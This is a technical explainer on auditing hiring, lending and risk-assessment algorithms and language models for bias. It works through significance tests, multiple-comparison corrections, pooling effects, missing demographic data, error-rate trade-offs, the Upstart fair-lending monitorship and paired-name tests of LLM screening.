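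With very few applicants the z-test becomes unreliable, because it approximates the distribution of chance results with a smooth bell curve. A common guideline is to use Fisher's exact test instead when either group's expected number of selections or rejections is below five. Suppose a tool advances 8 of 10 White applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants. The z-statistic is 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 2.5%. Fisher's test is calculated with the total number advancing fixed at 11. There are 167,960 ways to choose 11 of the 20 applicants, and 11,720 of them, or 7%, produce a gap at least this wide in either direction, so the result is no longer significant. Courts have used both Fisher's test and the chi-squared test, which is equivalent to the z-test for two groups but can also compare several groups at once.

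### Why many comparisons need a correction

A 5% chance of a false alarm is tolerable for one comparison, but the risk grows with each comparison added. New York City's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* requires ratios for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the fourteen combinations of the two. Comparing each group with the one that has the highest rate in its set makes 20 comparisons. If these were independent and the tool had no disparate impact, the chance of at least one "significant" gap would be 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. The comparisons overlap, so the exact figure differs, but a false alarm is still likely. Comparing against the highest group adds to the problem, because that group's rate is often high partly by chance.

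The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, limits the chance of any false alarm by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a gap must have a probability below 0.25%, so the first example, at 0.7%, no longer qualifies. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps flagged. The auditor sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and sets a threshold of 1/20 of 5% for the first, 2/20 for the second and so on. The auditor then flags the last result that falls within its threshold and every result before it. The 0.7% would qualify if it were the third smallest, since the third threshold is 0.75%.

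Correcting for multiple comparisons can change the findings considerably. Bommasani and colleagues tested 772 jobs for adverse impact on Black applicants, and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction cut the share flagged from 17.6% to 10.6%. For Hispanic applicants it cut the share from 6.1% to 0.8%. They add that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in enforcement, because an agency can choose to investigate a single employer. The correction also gives a vendor who hopes to find no adverse impact a reason to add pointless comparisons, since each one makes the remaining tests stricter. Fixing the list of comparisons in advance also helps prevent this.

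### How pooling hides gaps

An employer uses the same tool for two jobs, each with 100 applicants from group X and 100 from group Y.

| | X advanced | Y advanced | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 |
| Second job | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.63 |
| Both jobs together | 130 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job has a 30-point gap between the groups, with a *z* of about 4.4, but the gaps run in opposite directions and cancel out when the jobs are pooled. Group Y's advantage in the second job does not help a member of group Y who wanted the first.

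Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist within either job. Suppose 80% of applicants advance for one job and 20% for another, regardless of group. If 80 of the 100 applicants from group X apply for the first job and 20 for the second, and the 100 applicants from group Y split the other way, the pooled rates are 68% for X and 32% for Y, a ratio of 0.47.

The remedy is to calculate the ratios job by job. If the jobs are too small for that, the auditor can use a stratified test, which compares the groups within each job and adds up the differences. The stratified test removes the false gap in the second case but doesn't help in the first, because gaps in opposite directions still cancel out.

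New York City allows extensive pooling of data, and the worked example in its rules combines a vendor's records from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues argue that this pooling is based on a misreading of the federal guidelines, which call for assessing adverse impact job by job. They found jobs with adverse impact at a vendor whose overall ratios all exceeded 0.8.

### Combined categories and very small groups

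Separate results for race and sex can miss a gap in the same way. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool advances 60 White men, 40 White women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women. Men and women both advance at 50%, as do White and Black applicants, so every ratio is 1. But White women and Black men advance at two thirds the rate of the other two groups. This is why the city requires combined categories.

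Testing combinations of race and sex makes the groups smaller and the results less stable. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, ran audits on US census survey data to find the combined group that each model served least accurately. That group differed in 58% of comparisons between two runs with different random seeds, which also changed the people sampled, even though Tomar had excluded groups with fewer than 25 people. Before reporting that a tool performs worst for a particular combined group, an auditor should check that the ranking holds in a second sample.

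The example in the city's rules has an even smaller group. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women and 215 of 412 White men, the group with the highest selection rate. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.789, just under four fifths. If the tool had selected one more of the women, the ratio would have been 0.90. The *z* is about 0.9, so an auditor can't tell from these data whether the tool disadvantages these applicants.

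City rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any category with less than 2% of the data. This threshold is odd, because the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people in the category and hardly at all on their share of the total. Another example in the rules has 168 applicants, of whom 4 are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor has to calculate their ratio. In an audit of 90,000 applicants, by contrast, the auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 1,700. Bommasani and colleagues use a minimum count instead, testing only jobs where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. Adding more months of data can also make a small group's figures usable, and the auditor can report the raw counts in the meantime.

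### What missing data do

Suppose another 50 people applied in the first example without stating their race. If all 50 were Black, the Black selection rate would be 30% (45 out of 150) if the tool rejected them all and 63% (95 out of 150) if it advanced them all. The published figure of 45% could therefore be as much as 15 points too high or 18 points too low.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), give the general form. If the tool advanced *a* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, then the group's true selection rate *s* must satisfy:

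$$\frac{a}{n+x} \;\le\; s \;\le\; \frac{a+x}{n+x}$$

Dividing both limits by the highest group's rate, 60%, gives an impact ratio between 0.50 and 1.06. A ratio above 1 would mean that Black applicants had the highest rate.

These are extremes, since it is unlikely that everyone who skips the question belongs to one group. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed published New York audits and found that 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, compared with 28% if the missing applicants had the same racial mix as the others. The milder assumption may also be wrong because, as Tomar notes, some groups may withhold the information more often than others.

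A better way to narrow the range is to use the tool's decisions on the people of unknown race, which the auditor already has. Suppose the tool advanced 30 of the 50 and rejected 20. In the worst case for Black applicants, all 20 who were rejected were Black and none of the 30 who advanced were, which gives a selection rate of 45 out of 120, or 37.5%. In the best case, all 30 who advanced were Black and none of the 20 who were rejected were, which gives 75 out of 130, or 58%. This shrinks the range from 33 points to about 20 without guessing anyone's race. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish selection rates for applicants of unknown race, which the city does not require.

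Imputing the missing races would produce a single estimate of the disparity, but with the distortions described earlier. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* cites two analyses of mortgage data in which estimates based on imputed race tended to overstate the true disparity.

### When the employer's cut-off is not the median

The scoring rate corresponds to an employer advancing the top half of all applicants. Few employers do exactly that, and some advance only a small fraction. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this can matter, using two groups whose scores have the same average, 50, but different spreads. In one version, the standard deviation is 6 for group A and 14 for group B. Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio at the median is 1.

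If the employer interviews only people who score above 60, about 24% of group B and 5% of group A get through, a ratio of 0.20. Lowering the cut-off to 44 lets through 84% of group A and 67% of group B, which puts group B at a disadvantage, with a ratio of 0.79. The same scores can favour either group or neither, depending on the cut-off, and the city's formula compares the groups only at the point where the scores favour neither.

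Filippi and colleagues, who worked at the auditing firm Holistic AI, also checked a real case, a recruitment company that had ten models scoring candidates from 0 to 100 and used a cut-off of 50. With data on 77,460 candidates, they compared ratios at the company's cut-off with ratios at the median, for sex and for ethnicity. The two methods gave different results under the four-fifths rule in 4 of the 20 comparisons. In three of these, the ratio was below 0.8 at the company's cut-off but above 0.8 at the median.

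They propose two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, and the other measures the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. When used without any information about employers, both give equal weight to a cut-off that rejects 5% of applicants and one that rejects 95%. For a single employer with a known cut-off, the obvious choice is to calculate the ratio at that cut-off. For a vendor with many customers, a curve showing the ratio at each cut-off would let every customer find the ratio for the cut-off it uses.

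Comparing pass rates at the right cut-off isn't enough if recruiters see the scores. Raghavan and Kim note that an employer could pick a cut-off at which two groups pass at the same rate, even though one group ranks well above the other among those who pass. A recruiter who works down the list from the top would then reach the higher-ranked group first.

### Reading a published audit: PwC, May 2026

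PwC published its audit as a short web page with one table. The page names neither the tool nor the auditor. These are the results for sex and for race, with rejection rates added:

| Group | Applications | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 53,448 | 78.53% | 1.00 | 21.47% |
| Women | 33,578 | 76.32% | 0.97 | 23.68% |
| Two or more races | 3,955 | 86.22% | 1.00 | 13.78% |
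| White | 24,464 | 86.17% | 1.00 | 13.83% |
| Black | 6,550 | 83.21% | 0.97 | 16.79% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 6,674 | 80.27% | 0.93 | 19.73% |
| Asian | 41,715 | 70.27% | 0.81 | 29.73% |

The first step is to check where the numbers came from. PwC supplied 95,715 records of applications made between June 2025 and April 2026, each marked as having passed or not. It calls these "historic data" and says it had not yet deployed the tool. New York City's rules, however, define "historical data" as data from an employer's use of the tool, so these records cannot qualify. The city's *§ 5-302 Data Requirements* would have allowed PwC, as a first-time user, to rely on other employers' historical data. PwC's page does not explain who or what decided that an application had passed. The table describes the tool if the auditor ran it on old applications, but a different process if the marks record PwC's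 earlier screening.

PwC had no data for two of the seven racial categories, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander and Native American or Alaska Native. It is unlikely that nobody from either group applied in ten months, so the data are probably missing because of how the answers were collected or coded. The auditor then removed incomplete applications and those flagged for manual review, without reporting how many there were of either. If the tool raises those flags, and raises them more often for one group, the audit has discarded part of what it was supposed to measure.

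The result for sex resembles the third row of the earlier table. The ratio of 0.97 is well above the four-fifths threshold. With 87,026 people, though, *z* is about 7.6, so the gap is small but very probably real.

Asian applicants are the largest group and have the lowest pass rate. Their ratio of 0.81 satisfies the four-fifths rule, but it would have failed if about 540 fewer of the 41,715 Asian applicants had passed. Their pass rate is 16 percentage points below that of White applicants (*z* ≈ 46). At the White rate, roughly 6,600 more Asian applicants would have passed. The ratio looks mild because most applicants pass, but Asian applicants failed more than twice as often as White applicants. A reader who checks the table only for ratios below 0.8 will find none and may conclude that there is no disparity to explain.

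The gap may have an innocent explanation. PwC does not state which jobs the applications were for. If there were several, and Asian applicants applied more often for those with low pass rates, pooling the jobs could account for some or all of the gap. Pooling could also hide jobs where the gap is much wider. Telling which is the case would require results by job, which PwC did not publish.

Only the combined categories show that Hispanic women's pass rate was 4 percentage points lower than Hispanic men's, nearly twice the gap between women and men overall. The row for women of two or more races is missing. Subtracting the men from that group's total leaves 1,435 people, a few of whom may not have stated their sex. They make up under 2% of the data, so the auditor could leave out their ratio, but the city's rules still require a justification, the number of applicants and their selection rate.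 PwC's page gives none of these. The omission doesn't seem to hide anything alarming, since about 86% of the 1,435 passed.

The racial groups total 83,358 people, 12,357 fewer than the records PwC supplied. The rules require disclosure of how many people were left out because their category was unknown, but PwC does not separate them from the applications it removed for other reasons. Judging from the table, about 3,900 people stated their sex but not their race, and about 82% of them passed, leaving some 720 who failed. Pushing the Asian ratio below 0.8 would take about 780 more failed Asian applicants and no more successful ones, so this group alone could not do it, even if everyone in it who failed was Asian. An unknown number of others may have stated neither sex nor race. PwC could settle whether the missing people would push the ratio below 0.8 by publishing how many of these others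 there were and how many passed.

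## What should be tested when selection rates are not enough?

Even with results for every job, an auditor could not tell whether the applicants who failed PwC's screening would have done the work well. A tool can pass two groups at the same rate while making far more mistakes about one of them, and it can pass them at very different rates without making any mistakes. The auditor therefore has to compare the tool's predictions with what later happened, and ask whether it predicts the right thing.

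### Error rates and calibration

Suppose 500 people from group X and 500 from group Y apply for a job, and 250 of group X (50%) and 160 of group Y (32%) would do it well. These percentages are the groups' base rates. They may differ for reasons unrelated to talent, such as unequal access to training. A tool that predicted perfectly would advance exactly those 410 people, and the impact ratio would be 0.64, below the four-fifths threshold.

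Real tools make mistakes in both directions. The **false negative rate** is the share rejected among people who would do well, and the **false positive rate** is the share advanced among people who would not. A score is **calibrated** by group if, among people with the same score, the same share of each group goes on to do well.

The table compares three tools that only recommend or reject. They treat group X identically and differ in how they treat group Y.

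| | Group X, all three tools | Group Y, calibrated tool | Group Y, equal error rates | Group Y, equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants advanced | 250 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 196 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Of those advanced, would do well | 200 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 128 (65%) | 110 (44%) |
| Of those rejected, would do well | 50 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 32 (11%) | 50 (20%) |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% | 20% | 31% |
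| False positive rate | 20% | 6% | 20% | 41% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

A recommendation from the calibrated tool means the same for both groups, but the tool rejects half of the capable people in group Y and a fifth of those in group X. Equal error rates remove that difference, but the employer will then notice that recommended people from group Y do well less often, and may start to discount their recommendations. The last tool reaches an impact ratio of 1 by taking the calibrated tool's choices and adding 150 rejected members of group Y at random. It still rejects capable people from group Y more often, and it advances twice the share of unsuitable ones, who may then fail in the job.

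Better engineering would not remove the conflict unless it removed the mistakes. If *b* is a group's base rate, the share of its advanced applicants who do well is:

$$\frac{b\,(1-\text{FNR})}{b\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-b)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Here FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. If both are the same for two groups but *b* differs, the result differs too, unless FPR is zero. If FPR is zero, the same problem arises among the rejected applicants, unless FNR is also zero. So when base rates differ, a tool of this kind can be calibrated and have equal error rates only if it never makes a mistake. It could then have both equal error rates and equal selection rates only if it advanced suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, which would make it useless.

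*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) gives the usual names for these criteria. "Demographic parity" requires equal selection rates, "equalized odds" requires equal false positive and false negative rates, and "equal opportunity" requires only equal false negative rates.

Which measure matters most depends on who is harmed by each kind of mistake. In hiring, a false negative costs a capable applicant a job. In predicting crime, a false positive is someone wrongly expected to reoffend, and it can keep a harmless person in prison. The best-known dispute over measures concerned COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending in the United States. The news organisation ProPublica criticised its error rates, while the developer, Northpointe, defended it on a different measure. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) uses the case to show how much the choice of measure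 can matter, without accusing either side of choosing in bad faith.

Error rates can also reveal problems with a tool that looks accurate overall. Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to assess the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) tested it on 1,881 people released in 2019. Its predictions were correct for 71.5% of them, but 71% did not return to prison within five years, so predicting that nobody would return would have been about as accurate. RisCanvi missed 84% of those who did return, and its false negative rates differed by up to 15 percentage points between demographic groups.

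Singh and Castillo's proposed replacement cut that gap to 5.9 points and the gap in false positive rates from 7.5 points to 0.5. But it wrongly labelled 27.8% of the people who did not return, up from 5.2%. Reporting only the gaps would hide this increase, so auditors should publish each group's error rates too.

### When nobody knows the true outcomes

Employers never learn how the people they rejected would have performed, and lenders never learn whether refused applicants would have repaid. Even for approved loans, the answer can take years. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) concludes that these missing outcomes make conventional accuracy measures unreliable on data from a deployed system. Hiring audits rely on selection rates partly because calculating them doesn't require true outcomes.

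Auditors can instead compare similar applicants. Ferrara proposes testing whether a ranking still depends on a trait such as sex after the auditor adjusts for task-relevant features such as education. This can distinguish a gap that education explains from one in which equally educated women rank lower. But the auditor has to decide which features are legitimate, because adjusting for a feature means accepting its use, even if the employer could have done without it.

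### Is the tool predicting the right thing?

All these measures compare a prediction with a recorded outcome, called the target. If the target is wrong, good results on every measure prove little. A score is valid if it measures what its users think it measures.

The classic example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and its users treated that as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5% of all recipients.

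*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked only those predictions would have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the flaw when they compared the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness.

Crime prediction has a similar problem. Singh and Castillo object to tools, including COMPAS, that use a new arrest as the target, because an arrest is not a conviction and arrest rates often differ between groups. Returning to prison can also be a misleading measure, since some people return for crimes they committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to write rules that identify actual reoffending.

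Developers might train a hiring tool to predict a supervisor's rating or a recruiter's past decision. If recruiters used to pass over capable women, a tool that learns to do the same will count as accurate. The auditor should therefore ask what the developer trained the tool to predict, who recorded that outcome, and whether the record is biased. A good check is to compare people from different groups who received the same score, using other evidence of performance, such as a work sample that assessors grade without knowing who produced it.

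### How to search for a less discriminatory alternative

An auditor who finds a gap between groups should then test whether the developer could have avoided it. In US disparate impact cases, when a company defended a practice as necessary, a plaintiff could traditionally respond with a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same need with a smaller gap. For software, the search for such an alternative can be partly automated, because many of the models a developer could train are about equally accurate but have gaps of different sizes.

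Suppose the supermarket's vendor wants to improve its tool, which recommends women for supervisor jobs at 75% of the men's rate. The vendor first fixes the measure of accuracy, the measure of the gap, and the tolerance, which is the most accuracy it will give up. It sets aside some data for a final check. Then it trains a few hundred models, varying the input features, the technical settings and the random starting point. It plots each model's accuracy against its gap, using data on which the model was not trained. Five of the models might look like this:

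| Model | Correct predictions | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 80.0% | 0.75 |
| A | 79.8% | 0.84 |
| B | 79.5% | 0.78 |
| C | 79.2% | 0.92 |
| D | 77.0% | 0.98 |

The vendor can rule out model B, because A is both more accurate and closer to equality. The choice among the others depends on how much accuracy the vendor will give up. A vendor that accepts no loss keeps the current model, one that accepts half a percentage point chooses A, and one that accepts a full point chooses C. The vendor then tests the chosen model on the data it set aside and checks that no other group is now worse off. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) defines the search differently, setting hard limits on the error rates and looking for the smallest gap within them.

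Researchers disagree about how much such a search can achieve. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and Kim, 2024) argues that an equally accurate model with a smaller gap "almost always exists", and that companies should have to look for it. Laufer and colleagues agree that there is room for improvement in most reasonable settings, but show that base rates and group sizes limit which combinations of accuracy and gap are possible. Finding the best model can take an impractical amount of computation, but finding a better one is usually feasible. In some of their tests, randomly varying the models reduced the gap on new data without reducing accuracy. Choosing a model by its results for each race can also carry legal risk for companies.

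### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of such a search concerns Upstart, a US platform that uses machine learning to approve and price personal loans for banks and investors. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges more than similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020 the two organisations and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights group, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. The agreement let the monitor choose the tests after consulting all three (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

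The monitor first tested whether any input was a close stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age. It found no evidence of this, but could not rule out that inputs acted as stand-ins in combination. It then compared approval rates, using estimated race, and treated any ratio below 0.90 as grounds for seeking alternatives. Only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. The monitor chose not to adjust for creditworthiness, since even a legitimate criterion might have a less discriminatory substitute.

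Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes how the monitor searched by trying many combinations of Upstart's variables and settings. The monitor judged accuracy by Upstart's own error measure, where lower is better. To estimate the error, it divided the loan data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The average of the five results had a standard error of 10 points, meaning that a repeat of the exercise would land within 10 points of that average about two thirds of the time. The monitor used 10 points as its tolerance.

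| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit figures assume that the current model's predictions are correct. The monitor doubted this, because all three models overpredicted defaults in a check on earlier loans. Model 2 was also practically as good as the current model at predicting default alone. The monitor would probably have recommended it, but Upstart replaced the current model before the analysis was complete. The monitor therefore asked Upstart to apply the method to future versions.

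According to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but rejected the tolerance. Upstart argued that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible, and that the right test is to run both models on the same data and measure the difference directly. The monitor replied that a difference can be real and still too small to matter. It warned that if an alternative must perform exactly as well as the current model, companies will rarely adopt one, and testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart says its own approach can reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

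Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another, because it compares them directly, which cancels out the effect of some parts of the data being harder to predict. But the monitor is right that this doesn't show whether the loss of accuracy matters. The monitor's own tolerance doesn't either, because it is based on a standard error, which measures noise rather than importance. With 15 tests instead of five, the monitor calculated a tolerance closer to 5 points, though it thought that was probably too narrow. The tolerance would have changed even though the business was the same. It would be clearer to agree in advance on a tolerance based on consequences, such as the share of profit a lender should be prepared to lose.

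The monitor also found some evidence that small differences in error shrink once models are in use. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. However, the monitor had used later data to choose the alternative's variables, which weakens the comparison.

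### Picking the model that looks best

The abundance of similar models also makes audits easier to cheat. A developer who knows which measure an audit uses can train hundreds of models and submit the one that does best on it, even if the result is luck.

In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) show that a model's measured fairness can depend on how the data are divided for training and testing. Using mortgage data from Boston, they trained four types of model to approve men and women at similar rates, and repeated the exercise with ten random divisions of the data. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, had the largest average gap in approval rates, at 20 percentage points compared with 9 to 11 for the others. But in its best run the gap was only 6.7 points, smaller than any other model's in that run. A developer who reported only that run could present the type of model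 with the largest average gap as the fairest. The gap can also change when a model is applied to a different population. When they trained the models on one part of the city and tested them on another, the gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points.

Developers can also choose the groups or the measure after seeing the results, which *Fairness Hacking* treats as two forms of the same abuse. Plaintiffs can exploit flexible models too. Laufer and colleagues imagine one who proposes a rule that selects exactly the right people in the company's old data and everyone in its new data. The rule's measured accuracy is perfect and it shows no gap between groups, but it is useless for choosing among future applicants. They conclude that courts can't judge an alternative by its measured performance alone and must also ask whether it is reasonable, for instance whether it is much more complex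 than the original.

The choice of model can also change the prediction for an individual. Singh and Castillo compared 78 models of similar accuracy and fairness. About 70% of the released prisoners received the same prediction from all of them, but for the other 30% the prediction depended on the model. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the models. This gives prisoners the benefit of the doubt, but misses more people who will reoffend.

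The simplest safeguard against lucky results is to repeat the fairness test on many divisions of the data and report the average and the spread, as developers already do for accuracy. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) extends this to the developer's other design decisions, examining how fairness varies across the models that different choices would have produced. Black, Gillis and Hall also want developers to record every analysis they ran and to register their testing plan in advance. Chou, Huynh and colleagues found in *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) that none of the regulatory settings they surveyed requires such registration. They recommend it, along with dated model versions, so that a developer cannot pick a convenient model after a dispute begins.

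A commissioned auditor could require the log of discarded models as a condition of the work, but would still depend on the developer to keep it honestly. Test data that the developer has never seen offer stronger protection. Black, Gillis and Hall suggest that regulators keep such data secret, as bank supervisors sometimes do with stress-test scenarios. The regulator would have to replace the data regularly, because developers who can keep submitting models will eventually find one that passes even a hidden test.

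## How is a language model audited for bias?

A language model has no fixed task, unlike Upstart's model and RisCanvi, which each make one kind of prediction from a fixed set of inputs. Suppose the supermarket chain replaces its vendor's tool with a general-purpose language model. Someone at head office writes a prompt, the instruction sent to the model with every application, to find out whom to interview for shift supervisor. A store manager uses the same model to draft rejection letters. Later the chain runs it as an agent, which looks up applicants in a database, emails them and books interviews by itself.

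*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues against a single fairness threshold for a general-purpose model, such as an impact ratio of 0.8, because its developers don't foresee many of its uses. Good results in one use also don't carry over to the next. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests weighted by the harm at stake, found that even the best models' results varied considerably between applications.

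An auditor can test a language model in one use at a time, such as screening job applications. The auditor has to keep the model's version, the prompt, the settings and any tools the model can call the same throughout the test, because rewording even one sentence of the prompt could change who gets an interview. The auditor also has to allow for chance, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may accept an application on one run and reject it on the next. Setting the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it.

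If the chain has used the model on real applicants, the auditor can calculate selection rates as before. But a language model can also process thousands of invented applications at little cost, so most published audits use paired tests, the method that housing researchers once used on landlords. Paired tests detect disparate treatment well, but they can't detect disparate impact from, say, a penalty for career gaps, because both applications in a pair have the same gaps, so a thorough audit needs selection rates as well.

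### A paired test, step by step

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a paired test on 14 language models. They invented four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, producing 24,024 complete pairs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, drawn from lists used in earlier field experiments.

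The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Each candidate went to the model separately, so it could not compare the two. The researchers used the same prompt for every model and set the temperature to zero. These are the results for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023:

| Answers to the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer for both candidates | 22,628 |
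| Yes to the White name only | 953 |
| Yes to the Black name only | 443 |

The gap is the difference between the last two rows, divided by the number of pairs:

$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} \approx 2.12 \text{ percentage points}$$

If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

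$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|953 - 443| - 1)^2}{953 + 443} \approx 186$$

Chance would push this figure above 3.84 in only 5% of tests, so a value of 186 all but rules out chance. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points. The four pairs that share each advertisement may get similar answers, so Gao and colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling whole advertisements instead of single pairs.

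Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If about half the candidates had received a yes, comparing them as two unrelated groups would have tripled the margin of error. But the paired test can also detect gaps that other audits would not flag. If half of the White names received a yes, a gap of 2.12 points would give an impact ratio of 0.96, well above the four-fifths threshold.

When the deployed system runs with some randomness, the auditor should also submit the same application several times. The share of answers that change across these repeats is called the noise floor. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study in which a clinical agent changed its action in 8.7% of such repeats. If that agent's action also changed in about 9% of cases when the patient's race was switched, the switch might have had no effect.

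The disparity between groups has to be compared with a noise floor measured in the same way. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentFairBench* that the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups is naturally wider than the difference between two runs, about 2.25 times as wide when the variation is purely random. In an earlier draft, they found a ratio of about 2.4 and treated it as a substantial disparity.

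When an audit finds no bias, the auditors should show that their test could have detected it. They can add a disparity of known size to the results and check that the analysis recovers it. They can also add information that ought to change the model's answer, as *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) did by inserting signs of serious illness into patients' records. If those signs didn't change the answers either, the model would look fair only because nothing the auditors added affected its answers.

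### Anti-bias prompts and realistic detail

In early tests in 2023, Tamkin and colleagues asked language models to decide short invented cases about matters such as jobs and credit. Telling the models to disregard race, gender and age substantially reduced bias, which suggested that the right prompt could largely solve the problem.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated this kind of test and then made it more realistic. They gave models résumés with varied names and one of four anti-bias instructions. In this simple version, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero. They then added a real company's name, location and a description of its culture, and kept the anti-bias instructions. With details from Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B, a model anyone can download, rose from 2 to 11 percentage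 points in favour of Black candidates. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The effect of each added detail was hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also instructed them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gap remained about the same size after the researchers deleted the language about diversity, a possible explanation for this direction, from Meta's description.

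Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of its written reasoning mentioned either. Removing names would not have been enough, since the models also favoured candidates affiliated with historically Black colleges over those affiliated with mostly White ones. Editing the models' intermediate calculations to neutralise the patterns associated with race and gender brought every gap below 2.5 points. An employer can do this only with white-box access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't normally have.

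### Why studies disagree about who benefits

Other experiments have found a gap in the opposite direction, or no gap. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, accepted or ranked job applicants, loan applicants and emergency department patients. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of the job advertisement.

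| Experiment | Output | Sign of group membership | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2023 model | Interview decision | Name | White names by 2.1 points, men by 1.9 |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Interview decision | Name | Black names by up to 3.0 points and women by up to 5.8, or nobody |
| Karvonen and Marks | Interview decision, with company details | Mostly name | Black candidates and women, by up to 12 points |
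| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rating, decision or ranking | Name | Nobody, after correction for 36 comparisons |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Name, title, pronouns and wording | Men by 1.0% to 2.8% |
| *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* | Recruiter's score | Mainly an explicit label | Men and White candidates, with some advertisements |

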